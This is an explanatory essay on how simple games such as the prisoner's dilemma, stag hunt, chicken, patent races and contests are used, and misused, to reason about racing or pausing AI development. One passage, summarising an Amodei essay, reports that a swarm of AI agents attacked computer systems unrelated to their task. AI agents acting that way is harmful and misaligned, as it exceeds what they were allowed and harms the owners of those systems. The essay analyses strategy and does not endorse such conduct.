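# When Simple Games Help and When They Mislead in Reasoning About AI Strategy

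## Which games are used to think about AI strategy, and how do they work?

AI macrostrategy is reasoning about which large-scale actions by states, companies and others lead to good or bad outcomes from advanced AI. Much of it concerns rivals, such as two companies or two countries, that each decide how fast to develop AI without controlling what the other does. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices like these, where one party's result depends on what another does. People who argue about AI strategy tend to borrow its simplest models, called toy games, which are deliberately limited to a few players, a few moves and assumed payoffs.

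The everyday argument that most often leads to a toy game is "if we stop, they will not." In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh cite a version from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement to slow down together was very hard to get.

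When people predict that a rival "will not stop," they are usually making a claim about what the rival wants, which is that it would rather race while we pause than have both sides pause. They also tend to claim that we would rather race too than pause alone. These are claims about payoffs, and once someone has written the payoffs down, anyone can check what follows from them.

In game theory, a player is anyone whose choice affects the result, and a move is one of the options open to a player. In games about AI, the basic moves are to race (develop as fast as possible) and to pause (stop developing). Some models add a third, to pace, which means advancing only as fast as safety work allows. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome, counting everything that player cares about, which may include other people. A dominant strategy is a move that is best for a player whatever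 the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of moves, one per player, where no player can gain by changing only their own move. In a repeated game, the same players meet more than once, so each can respond to what the others did earlier.

### Two players, two moves

A table called a "2x2 matrix" lists the four possible outcomes when two players each choose between two moves. The first letter in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

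| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | R, R | S, T |
| **A races** | T, S | P, P |

In the traditional notation, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), T is the temptation payoff for being the only one to defect (here, to race), R is the reward when both cooperate, P is the punishment when both defect, and S is the "sucker" payoff for being the only one to cooperate.

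If the other player pauses, racing yields T and pausing yields R, so the better move depends on which is larger. If the other player races, racing yields P and pausing yields S. These two comparisons are enough to distinguish the games relevant here, except for the prisoner's dilemma and deadlock, which differ in whether R or P is larger.

| Game | Order of payoffs | Best reply to a pause | Best reply to racing |
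|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | race | race |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | race | race |
| Stag hunt | R > T ≥ P > S | pause | race |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | race | pause |
| Harmony | R > T and S > P | pause | pause |

In deadlock, both players prefer mutual racing to mutual pausing, so neither has any reason to want an agreement. The single-round payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) have this form: a player gets 2.4 for racing while the other pauses, 2 if both race, 1 if both pause, and 0.6 for pausing while the other races. In harmony, each player does better by pausing whatever the other does, so both pause without needing an agreement.

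In the analysis so far, only the order of the payoffs matters. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma in order to dispute it, cautions readers not to rely on its numbers for anything beyond their order. The sizes of the payoffs also matter once a player is unsure what the other will do and has to weigh probabilities, as the stag hunt will show.

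The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the **prisoner's dilemma** with a story about caps. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one. Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Each can keep their cap or give it to the other. Suppose each values their original cap at 1, the other cap at 2, and both together at 3. If both give, each gets 2. If both keep, each gets 1. If Bill keeps and Rose gives, he gets 3 and she gets 0.

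If Rose gives, Bill gets 2 by giving and 3 by keeping. If she keeps, he gets 0 by giving and 1 by keeping. Keeping is his dominant strategy because it pays him more whatever she does. The same is true for Rose, so both keep and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each if both had given.

Bill can reach this result from his own payoffs, without predicting what Rose will do. More trust would not help, because he does better by keeping his cap even if he is certain that Rose will give hers. The dilemma can remain even when only one of them is tempted. If Bill does better by keeping his cap whatever Rose does, and Rose knows this, she will keep hers too, as long as she prefers keeping it to giving it away for nothing.

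Changing the payoffs does help, but the effect of a penalty depends on which conduct it covers. A fine of 1.5 on all keeping lowers T from 3 to 1.5 and P from 1 to −0.5, so giving becomes dominant and the game becomes harmony. If the fine falls only on someone who keeps while the other gives, T is 1.5 but P stays at 1, and the game becomes a stag hunt. Giving is now the best reply to giving, but keeping is still the best reply to keeping.

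Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at the Rand Corporation in early 1950 and had colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker came up with the story of two prisoners, each offered freedom for confessing against the other, to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford. The name first appeared in print in 1957.

In the **stag hunt**, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2001) sets each hunter's payoff at 4 for a stag hunted together, 3 for a hare whatever the other does, and 0 for hunting stag alone. Each hunter does best by matching the other, since hunting stag gives 4 rather than 3 if the other hunts stag, and hunting hare gives 3 rather than 0 if the other hunts hare. Neither move is therefore dominant, and there are two equilibria, one where both hunt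 stag and one where both hunt hare. Both hunters prefer the first.

Suppose a hunter thinks his partner will stay at his post with probability q. The stag is then worth 4q to him on average and the hare is worth 3, so he should stay only if q is above three quarters. At even odds, the hare is worth 3 and the stag only 2. Game theorists call the move that does better at even odds "risk-dominant". If the hare were worth only 1, the order of the payoffs would be the same and cooperation would still be one of two equilibria, but the hunter would only need q to be above one quarter. The confidence he needs in his partner therefore depends on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order.

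The number of hunters also matters. Suppose a hunt needs everyone to stay, and each partner is 90% likely to do so, independently of the rest. With one partner, that is above the three-quarters threshold. With three partners, the chance that all of them stay is about 73%, so a cautious hunter goes for the hare.

Skyrms traces the story to a passage in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*, and finds the same structure in David Hume's example of two men rowing a boat, where one man's effort achieves nothing unless the other rows too. Economists also call it the assurance game, and others call it a trust dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia's definition also includes cases where P is above T, for instance because a second hare hunter gets in the way.

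Repeating a prisoner's dilemma can turn it into a stag hunt. Skyrms begins with a dilemma in which T is 4, R is 3, P is 2 and S is 1, and supposes that each round has a 60% chance of being followed by another, for an average of two and a half rounds. He allows two strategies for the whole series: always defect, or cooperate until the other player defects and then always defect (the "trigger" strategy).

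With a 60% chance of another round, two trigger players earn 3 a round, or 7.5 each on average. Someone who always defects against a trigger player earns 4 once and then 2 a round, for an average of 7. Two constant defectors average 5 each, and a trigger player who meets one averages 4. The payoffs now rank R, T, P, S, which makes the game a stag hunt. If the chance of another round were below one half, the game would remain a prisoner's dilemma. Repetition makes cooperation possible here, but the players still have to trust each other. Even at 60%, playing trigger is the better choice only if a player thinks it more than two-thirds likely that the other is doing the same.

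In **Chicken**, two drivers head straight at each other, and the one who swerves loses face. Say a driver gets 1 for going straight while the other swerves, 0 if both swerve, −1 for swerving alone, and −10 for a crash. A driver then does best to go straight if the other will swerve (1 rather than 0) and to swerve if the other will go straight (−1 rather than −10). There are again two equilibria in which neither driver randomizes, but in each one driver goes straight and the other swerves, so the drivers prefer different equilibria.

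In another equilibrium, both players choose at random, each going straight one time in ten. Swerving and going straight then have the same expected payoff, −0.1, so neither player gains by changing the odds. Both go straight and crash in one meeting out of a hundred, even though both have calculated correctly.

The traditional way to win is to give up the ability to swerve. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window leaves the other to choose between swerving, for −1, and crashing, for −10. This works only if the other driver sees it in time and has not just done the same. Chicken takes its name from a dare among young drivers, and Bertrand Russell made it famous by comparing nuclear brinkmanship to it. Biologists use a game with the same payoffs, called hawk–dove, to study animals that can either fight over a resource or back off.

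All three games now appear in writing on AI. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, pairs capability races with the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship with chicken, and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt.

### Races and contests

A 2x2 matrix game doesn't represent time. Each player chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, and then both receive their payoffs. No player can be ahead or behind, speed up a little, or wait to see whether the rival has really stopped. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* distinguishes static games like this from dynamic ones, in which players move in a definite order. Repeating the game adds some time, but only as further rounds with the same payoff table. Theorists use two other families of model to study how hard to push and when.

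The first game is the race to a finish line, which comes from the economics of patents. In early models, each firm chose its research spending once. In later ones, firms could watch each other's progress and respond. One of these, *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg et al., 1983), shows how the chance of overtaking a leader can produce vigorous competition. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985), two players compete for an indivisible prize, which goes to the first to reach the line.

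In a simple example of such a race, two players take turns competing for a prize worth 6. On each turn, a player can stand still, take one step at a cost of 1, or take two steps at a cost of 4. If both players are two steps from the finish line, whoever moves first should pay 4 and take both steps, because after a single step the other player would take two and win. If the second player is instead three steps away, the first player can safely take one step per turn, because the second cannot reach the line in a single turn. The second player sees this and spends nothing, so the first wins for 2 instead of 4. Harris and Vickers find more generally that the winner of their race often behaves exactly as if it had no rival.

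That calm depends on the modeller's assumptions. The model assumes that the finish line is fixed, and that both players know where it is and know each other's positions. It also assumes that one player wins the whole prize, while the loser gets nothing and drops out. The legal scholar Parchomovsky (2000), in *Publish or perish*, objects to this last assumption even for patents. Instead of dropping out, a real firm that expects to lose may publish its findings to stop its rival from getting the patent.

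The second family is the contest, which needs no finish line or clock. Each player puts in effort or money that it doesn't get back, win or lose, and a contest success function turns these efforts into chances of winning. In the simplest version, which goes back to Gordon Tullock's work on lobbying and similar struggles, a player's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, so a player who puts in 20 against a rival's 10 has a two-thirds chance. Other versions differ in decisiveness, meaning how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. If the function squares each player's effort before taking shares, the player who puts in 20 has a four-in-five chance.

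Corchón's survey *The theory of contests* gives a formula for how much each player spends in equilibrium. With two equal players, the simple share rule and a prize worth 100, each player spends 25. Together they spend half the value of the prize, and each has a one-half chance of winning, the same as if neither had spent anything. Spending is proportional to the prize, so for a prize worth 40, each player spends 10.

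An all-pay auction is a contest in which everyone pays their bid and the highest bidder always wins the prize, however small the lead. In an ordinary contest, by contrast, a player who puts in less effort can still win by luck. The basic forms of both games treat the size of the prize as fixed, and players choose their effort once, without seeing what the others choose.

Political scientists have also used these simple games for decades to work out what arrangements would help states cooperate. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, treats the structure of payoffs as one explanation of why states cooperate or fail to, and considers strategies for changing it. Martin (1992), in *Interests, power, and multilateralism*, argues that the usefulness of multilateral organisations varies with the kind of cooperation problem that states face. People debating AI often match remedies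 to games in the same way.

| Game | What each player fears | Remedy usually drawn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Pausing alone while the rival races, as the rival always has reason to | Enforcement: penalties large enough that racing no longer pays |
| Stag hunt | Pausing alone because the rival lost confidence | Assurance: good evidence that the other side is pausing too |
| Chicken | A crash because neither side gave way | Commitment: a visible, binding move, or a settled rule about who yields |
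| Race to a finish line | Coming second and getting nothing | A smaller prize for coming first |
| Contest, including the all-pay auction | Spending heavily and losing anyway | A smaller prize, or a less decisive rule |

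## What are these games asked to prove, and what can they prove?

Each of those remedies is worth trying only if the AI race is the game it applies to, and people rarely check this in public argument. Most of those who call for racing, or for slowing down together, never draw a payoff matrix, but their claims about what rivals want and how rivals will respond are often enough to identify a specific game.

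### The public record

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the fullest cases for racing in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) would give whoever led in developing it a decisive military advantage, perhaps even the ability to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them. He thought a lead of a year or two would be enough, and that a few months might be enough if AI began to speed up its own development. He also thought China could catch up by building power and data centres faster than the United States and by stealing American algorithms, and he concluded that "the United States must win."

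Aschenbrenner called the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful", and his argument is game theory in words. He argued that a government that takes AI seriously enough to sign such a treaty will also see that falling a few months behind could leave it behind for good. It therefore has an incentive to break out of the treaty, and it has to fear that the other side will do the same. The incentive implies that T is above R, and the fear matters only if P is above S. Aschenbrenner also thought a neck-and-neck race the most dangerous situation, which suggests that R is above P. The resulting order, T > R > P > S, is that of a prisoner's dilemma.

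However, Aschenbrenner wanted a lead so that the country holding it could slow down when it mattered, for example by delaying for six months at a critical point to get better assurances of safety. That would take a lead of something like two years rather than two months, so the plan works only if American effort widens the gap. Yet he also expected China to mobilise once it saw trillion-dollar computing clusters and soaring AI revenue, in which case some of that effort would bring on the close race he feared. He was relying on much tighter security at American labs to preserve the lead.

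*Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes this worry further by describing Aschenbrenner's account of national security as performative, meaning that telling the story makes the dangers it describes more likely. Experimenters have found that just renaming a game can change how people play it, so the objection isn't far-fetched.

By July 2025, winning the AI race was official American policy. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has "Winning the Race" on its cover, and in the opening statement Donald Trump calls it a national security imperative to "achieve and maintain" unchallenged dominance in technology. These aren't quite the same goal, because a race ends when someone wins it, while maintaining dominance has no end point.

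At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei both argued that slowing down depended on what others did. According to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* (2026), Hassabis answered only "I think so" when asked about a pause that everyone joined. In a separate discussion with Amodei, he said that a slightly slower pace might be good but would require some coordination. Amodei replied that his side couldn't slow down because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace. He added that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the remaining competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident that they could work that out.

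Amodei was describing two games with different players. He doubted that anyone could enforce restraint between the United States and China, but expected the companies to manage it between themselves, and he proposed export controls to remove China from the game. Transformer's report attributes a much-quoted line from that discussion, that a slower timeline would be "better for the world", to Amodei, while the World Economic Forum's automated transcript attributes it to Hassabis. In the transcript, the line is a reply to a remark about AI taking a little longer to arrive, and it falls well short of endorsing a pause.

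Amodei went further in his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had begun to help build its own successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He proposed that companies pace AI development rather than pause it. Anthropic would begin by giving independent evaluators employee-like access, whatever its rivals did. Limiting the speed of progress would require coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually with authoritarian governments. In game terms, the evaluators provide assurance, because a rival has more reason to hold back if someone credible can confirm that Anthropic is holding back too.

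*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours, the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace. Trump was less receptive and blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* (The Times of Israel, 2026).

Other critics asked who would benefit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race to the bottom was dangerous, but questioned whether the industry should police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was currently winning. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, cite others who warned that government intervention might mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits. A symmetric payoff table leaves out this concern because it gives both players the same R, even though a joint slowdown is worth more to the leading company if it freezes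 the ranking.

Someone can support pacing AI development and still firmly reject pausing it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." In a game, these are separate claims. If a pause is merely infeasible, both sides may still prefer R to P, and the difficulty is reaching R. If a pause is undesirable even with full compliance, R is below P and the game is deadlock. Amodei gave reasons of both kinds. He warned that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which is an objection to a pause that those states ignore. He also argued that AI has great benefits and could be built safely, which would count against even a pause that everyone kept.

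The same month, Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reported a different objection. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks had called for a pause in training the most advanced models. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, answered that a training ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state." His objection concerns the burden of enforcement, which toy games usually set at zero. In the cap game, Bill and Rose each gain only 1 by swapping caps. If policing the exchange reduces each player's payoff by more than 1, they are better off with no agreement.

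### Racing, and having a reason to race

Most of these arguments start from the fact that companies and countries are racing to build AI. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, argued in 2026 that this doesn't show that building it fast is their best move, even if they care only about themselves. She imagines chess champions playing aggressively in a place where all the prizes are for checkers. They are playing chess, but they are making a bad mistake if they want to win a tournament.

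The distinction matters because people use the importance of winning the race to justify going fast, even if that badly harms others. They also use it to justify giving up on agreements, since rivals with so much to gain will presumably never stop. Grace argues that both justifications depend on the incentives having the structure of a race, not just on people racing.

She imagines a Trojan horse race, in which several cities each rush to drag a huge wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies bring in a similar prize. Any of the horses may contain treasure or enemy soldiers. Seeing other cities haul in horses is a poor reason to haul in the biggest one available.

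Some readers objected that the cities are too far apart. Soldiers hidden in a rival's horse would sack only the rival's city, whereas a rival's misaligned AI (one that pursues goals its makers didn't intend) might destroy everyone. One of these readers suggested putting all the competitors inside the same walls, dragging horses into different districts. That weakens the case for holding back while others carry on, because holding back no longer keeps anyone safe, but it doesn't show that racing is always best. If every other district would leave its horse outside, the one that brings its horse in creates all the danger, both to itself and to its neighbours. A reader who rejected the analogy outright still accepted that it could be rational either to play as hard as possible or to find a way to stop the whole game.

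### Four jobs for a toy game

If we can't tell from behaviour whether racing is wise, a model may help. The evidence it needs depends on its purpose, which may be to show that an outcome is possible, expose a hidden premise, make a conditional prediction or explain something that actually happened.

Showing that something is possible takes the least evidence, because one example with a correct proof is enough. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, for instance, gives a counterexample to the claim that competing companies could never stop developing a dangerous technology unless a government made them. In its model, two profit-seeking firms develop a technology that may end in disaster for both, and each sees at once if the other stops for good. At some point the danger of going further outweighs the extra profit, even for a firm whose rival has already stopped and will never catch up. A firm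 that stops at that point therefore knows that its rival will see this and stop too, so neither goes beyond it.

Real companies may not be able to do the same. The economist Robert Sugden examined this gap between model and world in *Credible Worlds* (2000). One of his examples is Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model of segregated housing, in which coins of two kinds stand for households that move if too few of their neighbours are like them. Even when every household would accept a mixed neighbourhood, the households tend to end up in segregated blocks. Sugden thought that people reason from the board to a city much as they reason from one city to another, and that they can do so with more confidence if the model's world is credible, meaning that it could be real given what they know about how things work. He compared this to a realistic novel, whose characters can be believable without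 ever having lived.

By that standard, the two firms in *Racing to Ruin* are a mixed case. It is easy to believe that companies respond to both profit and danger, but harder to believe that they know instantly when a rival stops and can never restart once they stop.

A toy game can also expose a premise that an argument needs but leaves out. For example, "they won't stop, so we have to race" holds in the prisoner's dilemma. In chicken, though, the best reply to a driver who will certainly go straight is to swerve, so believing that the rival won't stop is a reason to pause. The argument therefore also needs the premise that pausing while the rival races is worse than racing too. Anyone who thinks that two racers are much more likely than one to cause a catastrophe has reason to doubt that premise.

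The Davos remarks are another example. Transformer called the executives' position a prisoner's dilemma, because each would prefer to slow down but none would do so alone. Fudenberg and Koh start from the same remarks, but in their model, when the risk is high, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops, which makes it a coordination problem. The two accounts differ on whether a company would keep racing if it knew that the others had stopped. Hassabis's "I think so" is some evidence for coordination, although someone who advocates a general pause might not keep to it.

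We can find a premise like this through careful logic alone, but we need data to decide whether it is true.

Defenders of simple models can base much of their case on this second job. In *Why Model?* (2008), Joshua Epstein argued that anyone who makes a projection about society is already using a model, usually an implicit one whose assumptions nobody has written down or checked for consistency. Aschenbrenner's chapter is an example. It contains no payoff matrix, but its conclusion depends on the assumptions that the prize is decisive and that effort can widen a lead. Someone who rejects game theory but accepts the chapter still relies on both assumptions, and will find them harder to see than in an explicit game.

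A conditional prediction is more ambitious, since it tells people what to expect if certain conditions hold. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, two firms each choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety. Of racing and lasting joint pacing, only racing is an equilibrium when the level of risk is below a lower cutoff, only pacing is when it is above an upper cutoff, and both are in between.

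To turn this into a forecast, someone has to find out where real companies fall relative to the cutoffs. The cutoffs depend on how fast safety research advances, and on how much a firm's profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's. These quantities and the risk are all hard to measure. In the middle region, even someone who knew every number exactly couldn't say which outcome to expect.

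The forecast also depends on the model's assumptions that a disaster costs the firms only their future profits and that safety research moves at the same speed whatever they do. Amodei objects to imagining AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers' choices change the odds. His objection partly applies to this model, because the firms can reduce the danger by going more slowly but not by building more carefully.

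The best support for a conditional prediction would be a record of cases in which behaviour changed when the conditions did. Frontier AI has very few such cases, so people rely on comparison instead. Itzhak Gilboa and three colleagues, in *Economic Models as Analogies* (2014), proposed that economists often use models this way. A model is then an invented case alongside historical episodes and experiments, and a decision-maker judges which cases most resemble the decision at hand. This would explain why an economist can keep several models that contradict each other, since one case doesn't refute another. On this view, someone who compares the AI race to a stag hunt has to say how the two are alike and why those similarities matter more than the differences.

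Explaining an actual event is the hardest of the four jobs. The nine hours in September 2026 might have been a stag hunt, in which Amodei's commitment gave his rivals the confidence to join in. They might have been a prisoner's dilemma in which statements weren't binding, so a lab could praise restraint while planning to race. Or perhaps the leader wanted to freeze the ranking and the others didn't want to look reckless. All three explanations fit the announcements. To choose between them, a historian would need to know what the labs believed about each other, what they expected to gain, and whether they then slowed down.

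In *Prisoner's Dilemma Doesn't Explain Much* (2015), the philosophers Robert Northcott and Anna Alexandrova argue that the most famous of these games has rarely met this standard. Their main case comes from the First World War, when enemy units that faced each other for long periods often avoided shooting to kill. The political scientist Robert Axelrod explained this as cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Northcott and Alexandrova reply that the historical research he drew on, by Tony Ashworth, explains most of this behavior, and that the game adds little. Axelrod himself wrote that long cooperation made the two sides care about each other's welfare, which changes the payoffs that the game takes as given.

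A defender could answer that the game helped Axelrod see what to look for, such as whether the same units expected to meet again, but Ashworth had done his research without it. The criticism is narrower than the paper's title may suggest. A game that explains no particular event can still refute a claim that something is impossible, or reveal a missing premise in an argument.

### When a fable becomes advice

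The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein compared economic models to fables in *Dilemmas of an Economic Theorist* (2006). A fable leaves out most of life to make one point, and people who hear it may act a little differently. The story of the tortoise and the hare is a good warning against complacency, but it isn't useful for predicting the result of a race. Rubinstein is therefore sceptical of drawing practical advice directly from economic theory.

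Problems arise when people take advice from a fable and then, when criticized, defend it as only a fable. In his 2014 paper "Chameleons," the finance scholar Paul Pfleiderer gave that name to models whose conclusions people apply to policy even though the assumptions have a doubtful connection to the real world. When critics attack the assumptions, defenders reply that all models simplify and that this one is just theory, yet people keep using the policy conclusion. Pfleiderer also points out that a skilled theorist can find assumptions to support almost any result, so the existence of a model with a given conclusion is very weak evidence for that conclusion. He wants economists to check a model against everything else they know about the world before they apply it.

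A model of an AI race with a fixed finish line and a winner who takes everything could easily become a chameleon if someone used it to argue for racing and then, when a critic asked where the finish line was, called it a harmless simplification. Epstein's defence of explicit models only partly answers this problem. An assumption is easier to challenge when it is written down, but putting it in a payoff matrix can also make it seem more authoritative than it would as a sentence.

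Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, thinks the main difficulty comes earlier, in choosing what to model. He writes that economists studying a world with AI as capable as people reduce an extremely complicated reality to something like ten numbers and a few equations. The mathematics after that is usually right, but he suspects that economists often reach a conclusion by intuition and then select the assumptions that lead to it.

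Advanced AI may undermine assumptions so basic that modellers don't think to state them. For instance, models of competition usually assume that the players can be counted, but it may be possible to copy an AI system, split it or merge it with another. Kulveit also discusses comparative advantage, the principle that even a less productive worker can gain from trade. This principle would still hold in an economy full of AI workers that firms could copy at will, but human labour could sell for a ten-thousandth of the minimum wage.

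He backs this up with a calculation. Suppose an analysis assumes the usual answers to ten questions, each answer has a 60% chance of being right, and any one of them could reverse the conclusion if it were wrong. If the answers are independent, all ten are right only about 0.6% of the time. This figure somewhat overstates the problem, because two reversals can cancel out. If the choice is simply between racing and pausing, the conclusion is correct whenever the number of wrong answers is even. That happens almost exactly half the time, so the analysis is still no more reliable than a coin toss.

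Kulveit accepts that a modeller can do better either by including the missing considerations, even when they belong to politics or military technology, or by keeping to a narrow question and clearly marking where the model stops applying. He objects to people who build a narrow model and then present it as a forecast. Toy games are narrow by design, so their users mostly have to take the second approach. They need to find out which of a game's assumptions would reverse its conclusion if false, which philosophers call robustness analysis, and then look for evidence about those assumptions.

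## Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt?

The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt differ only in the best response to a rival that has paused. Someone who calls the AI race a prisoner's dilemma is therefore claiming that a government or company would rush to build superintelligence even if its rivals had paused.

That is believable if the prize looks large enough and the danger looks small enough. A model with four quantities can show both thresholds.

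### The danger at which the game changes

Suppose that two players can each race to build superintelligence or pause. If both pause, nothing changes and each gets 0, the baseline for the other payoffs. Winning with a safe AI is worth W, and losing to a rival whose AI is safe is worth L, which is usually negative. The first superintelligence built has probability p of being unsafe and causing a catastrophe in which everyone loses D. If both race, each is equally likely to win, and only the winner's AI matters.

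| Outcome for a player | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Races alone | T = (1 − p)W − pD |
| Both pause | R = 0 |
| Both race | P = (1 − p)(W + L)/2 − pD |
| Pauses alone | S = (1 − p)L − pD |

If the rival races, the risk of catastrophe is p whatever the player does, and racing adds an even chance of winning, so racing is better as long as W is above L and catastrophe isn't certain. If the rival pauses, racing is better only when T is above 0, that is, when (1 − p)W is greater than pD. This holds when p is below p* = W/(W + D). Racing is therefore dominant below p*, while above it each player does best by matching the other's choice.

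For example, let W be 10, L be −10 and D be 20, so that the switch point is 10/30, or one third.

| | p = 0.1 | p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Races alone (T) | 9 − 2 = 7 | 6 − 8 = −2 |
| Both pause (R) | 0 | 0 |
| Both race (P) | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0 − 8 = −8 |
| Pauses alone (S) | −9 − 2 = −11 | −6 − 8 = −14 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |

L does not appear in the formula for the switch point because the formula compares racing alone with pausing together. The rival has paused in both cases, so there is nobody to lose to. The odds of winning a two-sided race are also absent for this reason. Losing to China may be terrible, but in this model that can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

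It can still prevent cooperation in a stag hunt by raising how sure each side must be that the other will pause. At p = 0.4, a player whose rival pauses gains 2 by pausing too (0 rather than −2), while a player whose rival races gains 6 by racing too (−8 rather than −14). A player should therefore pause only if it is more than 75% sure that its rival will. If L were −30, the gain from racing against a racing rival would rise from 6 to 12, and the player would have to be about 86% sure.

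L also matters when the danger is low. If losing to a safe rival is no worse than a joint pause (L = 0), then at p = 0.1 mutual racing is worth 2.5 to each player. Both prefer it to a joint pause, so the game is deadlock. A strong favourite can have the same preference even when L is −10. With an 80% chance of winning, it values mutual racing at 3.4, while its rival values it at −7.4. The weaker side would then want an agreement to pause, but the stronger side would have no reason to sign it.

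Setting R at 0 also assumes that a joint pause holds and that no third party builds superintelligence in the meantime. If the risk that either assumption fails lowers the value of a joint pause to −3, racing alone, at −2, becomes better than pausing together, and the game at p = 0.4 is a prisoner's dilemma again.

### Three races and a building cost

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, addressed many of the same questions with three small games. In her arms race, a player who builds weapons loses 1, and a player with more weapons at the end of the round takes everything the other owns, which is worth 10. In the "suicide race," if anyone builds, each player loses the 10 they own, and each builder loses another 1. In the "safety-or-suicide race," building has a 50% chance of ending in doom and otherwise leads to the arms race payoffs, so each expected payoff is the average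 of the corresponding payoffs in the other two games.

| | Arms race | Safety-or-suicide race | Suicide race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds alone | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |
| Holds back alone | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Best move | Build | Do what the other does | Hold back |

All three are versions of the model above, with W at 10, L at −10, D at 10 and p at 0, 0.5 and 1. They add only a cost of building, which matters when the danger is very high. If building cost nothing, racing against a rival who races would be worthwhile at any p below 1, because even a tiny chance of winning would be a gain. Once building has a cost, that chance has to be large enough to justify it.

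Adding a cost of 1 to the earlier example, where D is 20, produces three ranges of p with different outcomes. Racing alone is now worth 9 − 30p, which is positive only if p is below 0.3. Racing against a racing rival gains 10(1 − p) − 1, which is positive only if p is below 0.9. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when p is below 0.3 and a stag hunt when p is between 0.3 and 0.9. Pausing is dominant when p is above 0.9.

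Grace compares this last situation to the way people all over the world avoid eating sand, without a treaty, because hardly anyone would gain by eating it. If AI were that dangerous, accurate information about the danger could largely replace an agreement, although some people would still be irrational or want unusual things. The size of this region depends on the cost of building. If that cost is 0.1 rather than 1, pausing is dominant only above a 99% chance of catastrophe. Grace says she made up her numbers and uses them only to argue that it is far from obvious that we are in an arms race.

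She also describes friends who share much of her pessimism but would race anyway. They argue that racing is worth it if there is a small chance of survival, our side would do a bit better with the future, and the others are going to build regardless. This reasoning works in the model when building is free, but it depends on the others building regardless. It explains why racing is the best reply to racing, which is also true in a stag hunt.

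Grace replies that safety work may help whoever wins, and that foreign values may not be much worse than local ones. If the second reply is right, L is closer to W. With L at 5 instead of −10, a player at p = 0.4 would need to be only 43% sure of its rival's restraint, down from 75%.

### The RAND model

The same two games appear in a RAND Corporation model. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) considers two countries developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can substitute for human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk.

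The country that gets AGI first receives A, and the other receives B for adopting it later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which covers dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war.

A country that accelerates while its rival doesn't raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. The increase is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), and accelerating is dominant when this exceeds c. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the increase is worth 0.25 × 8 = 2.

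| | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerates alone | 7 | 5 |
| Both stay at baseline | 6 | 6 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| Stays at baseline alone | 3 | 1 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |

The paper's title therefore names only one of the two games that its model produces. (A repeated version also counts what the countries gain along the way.)

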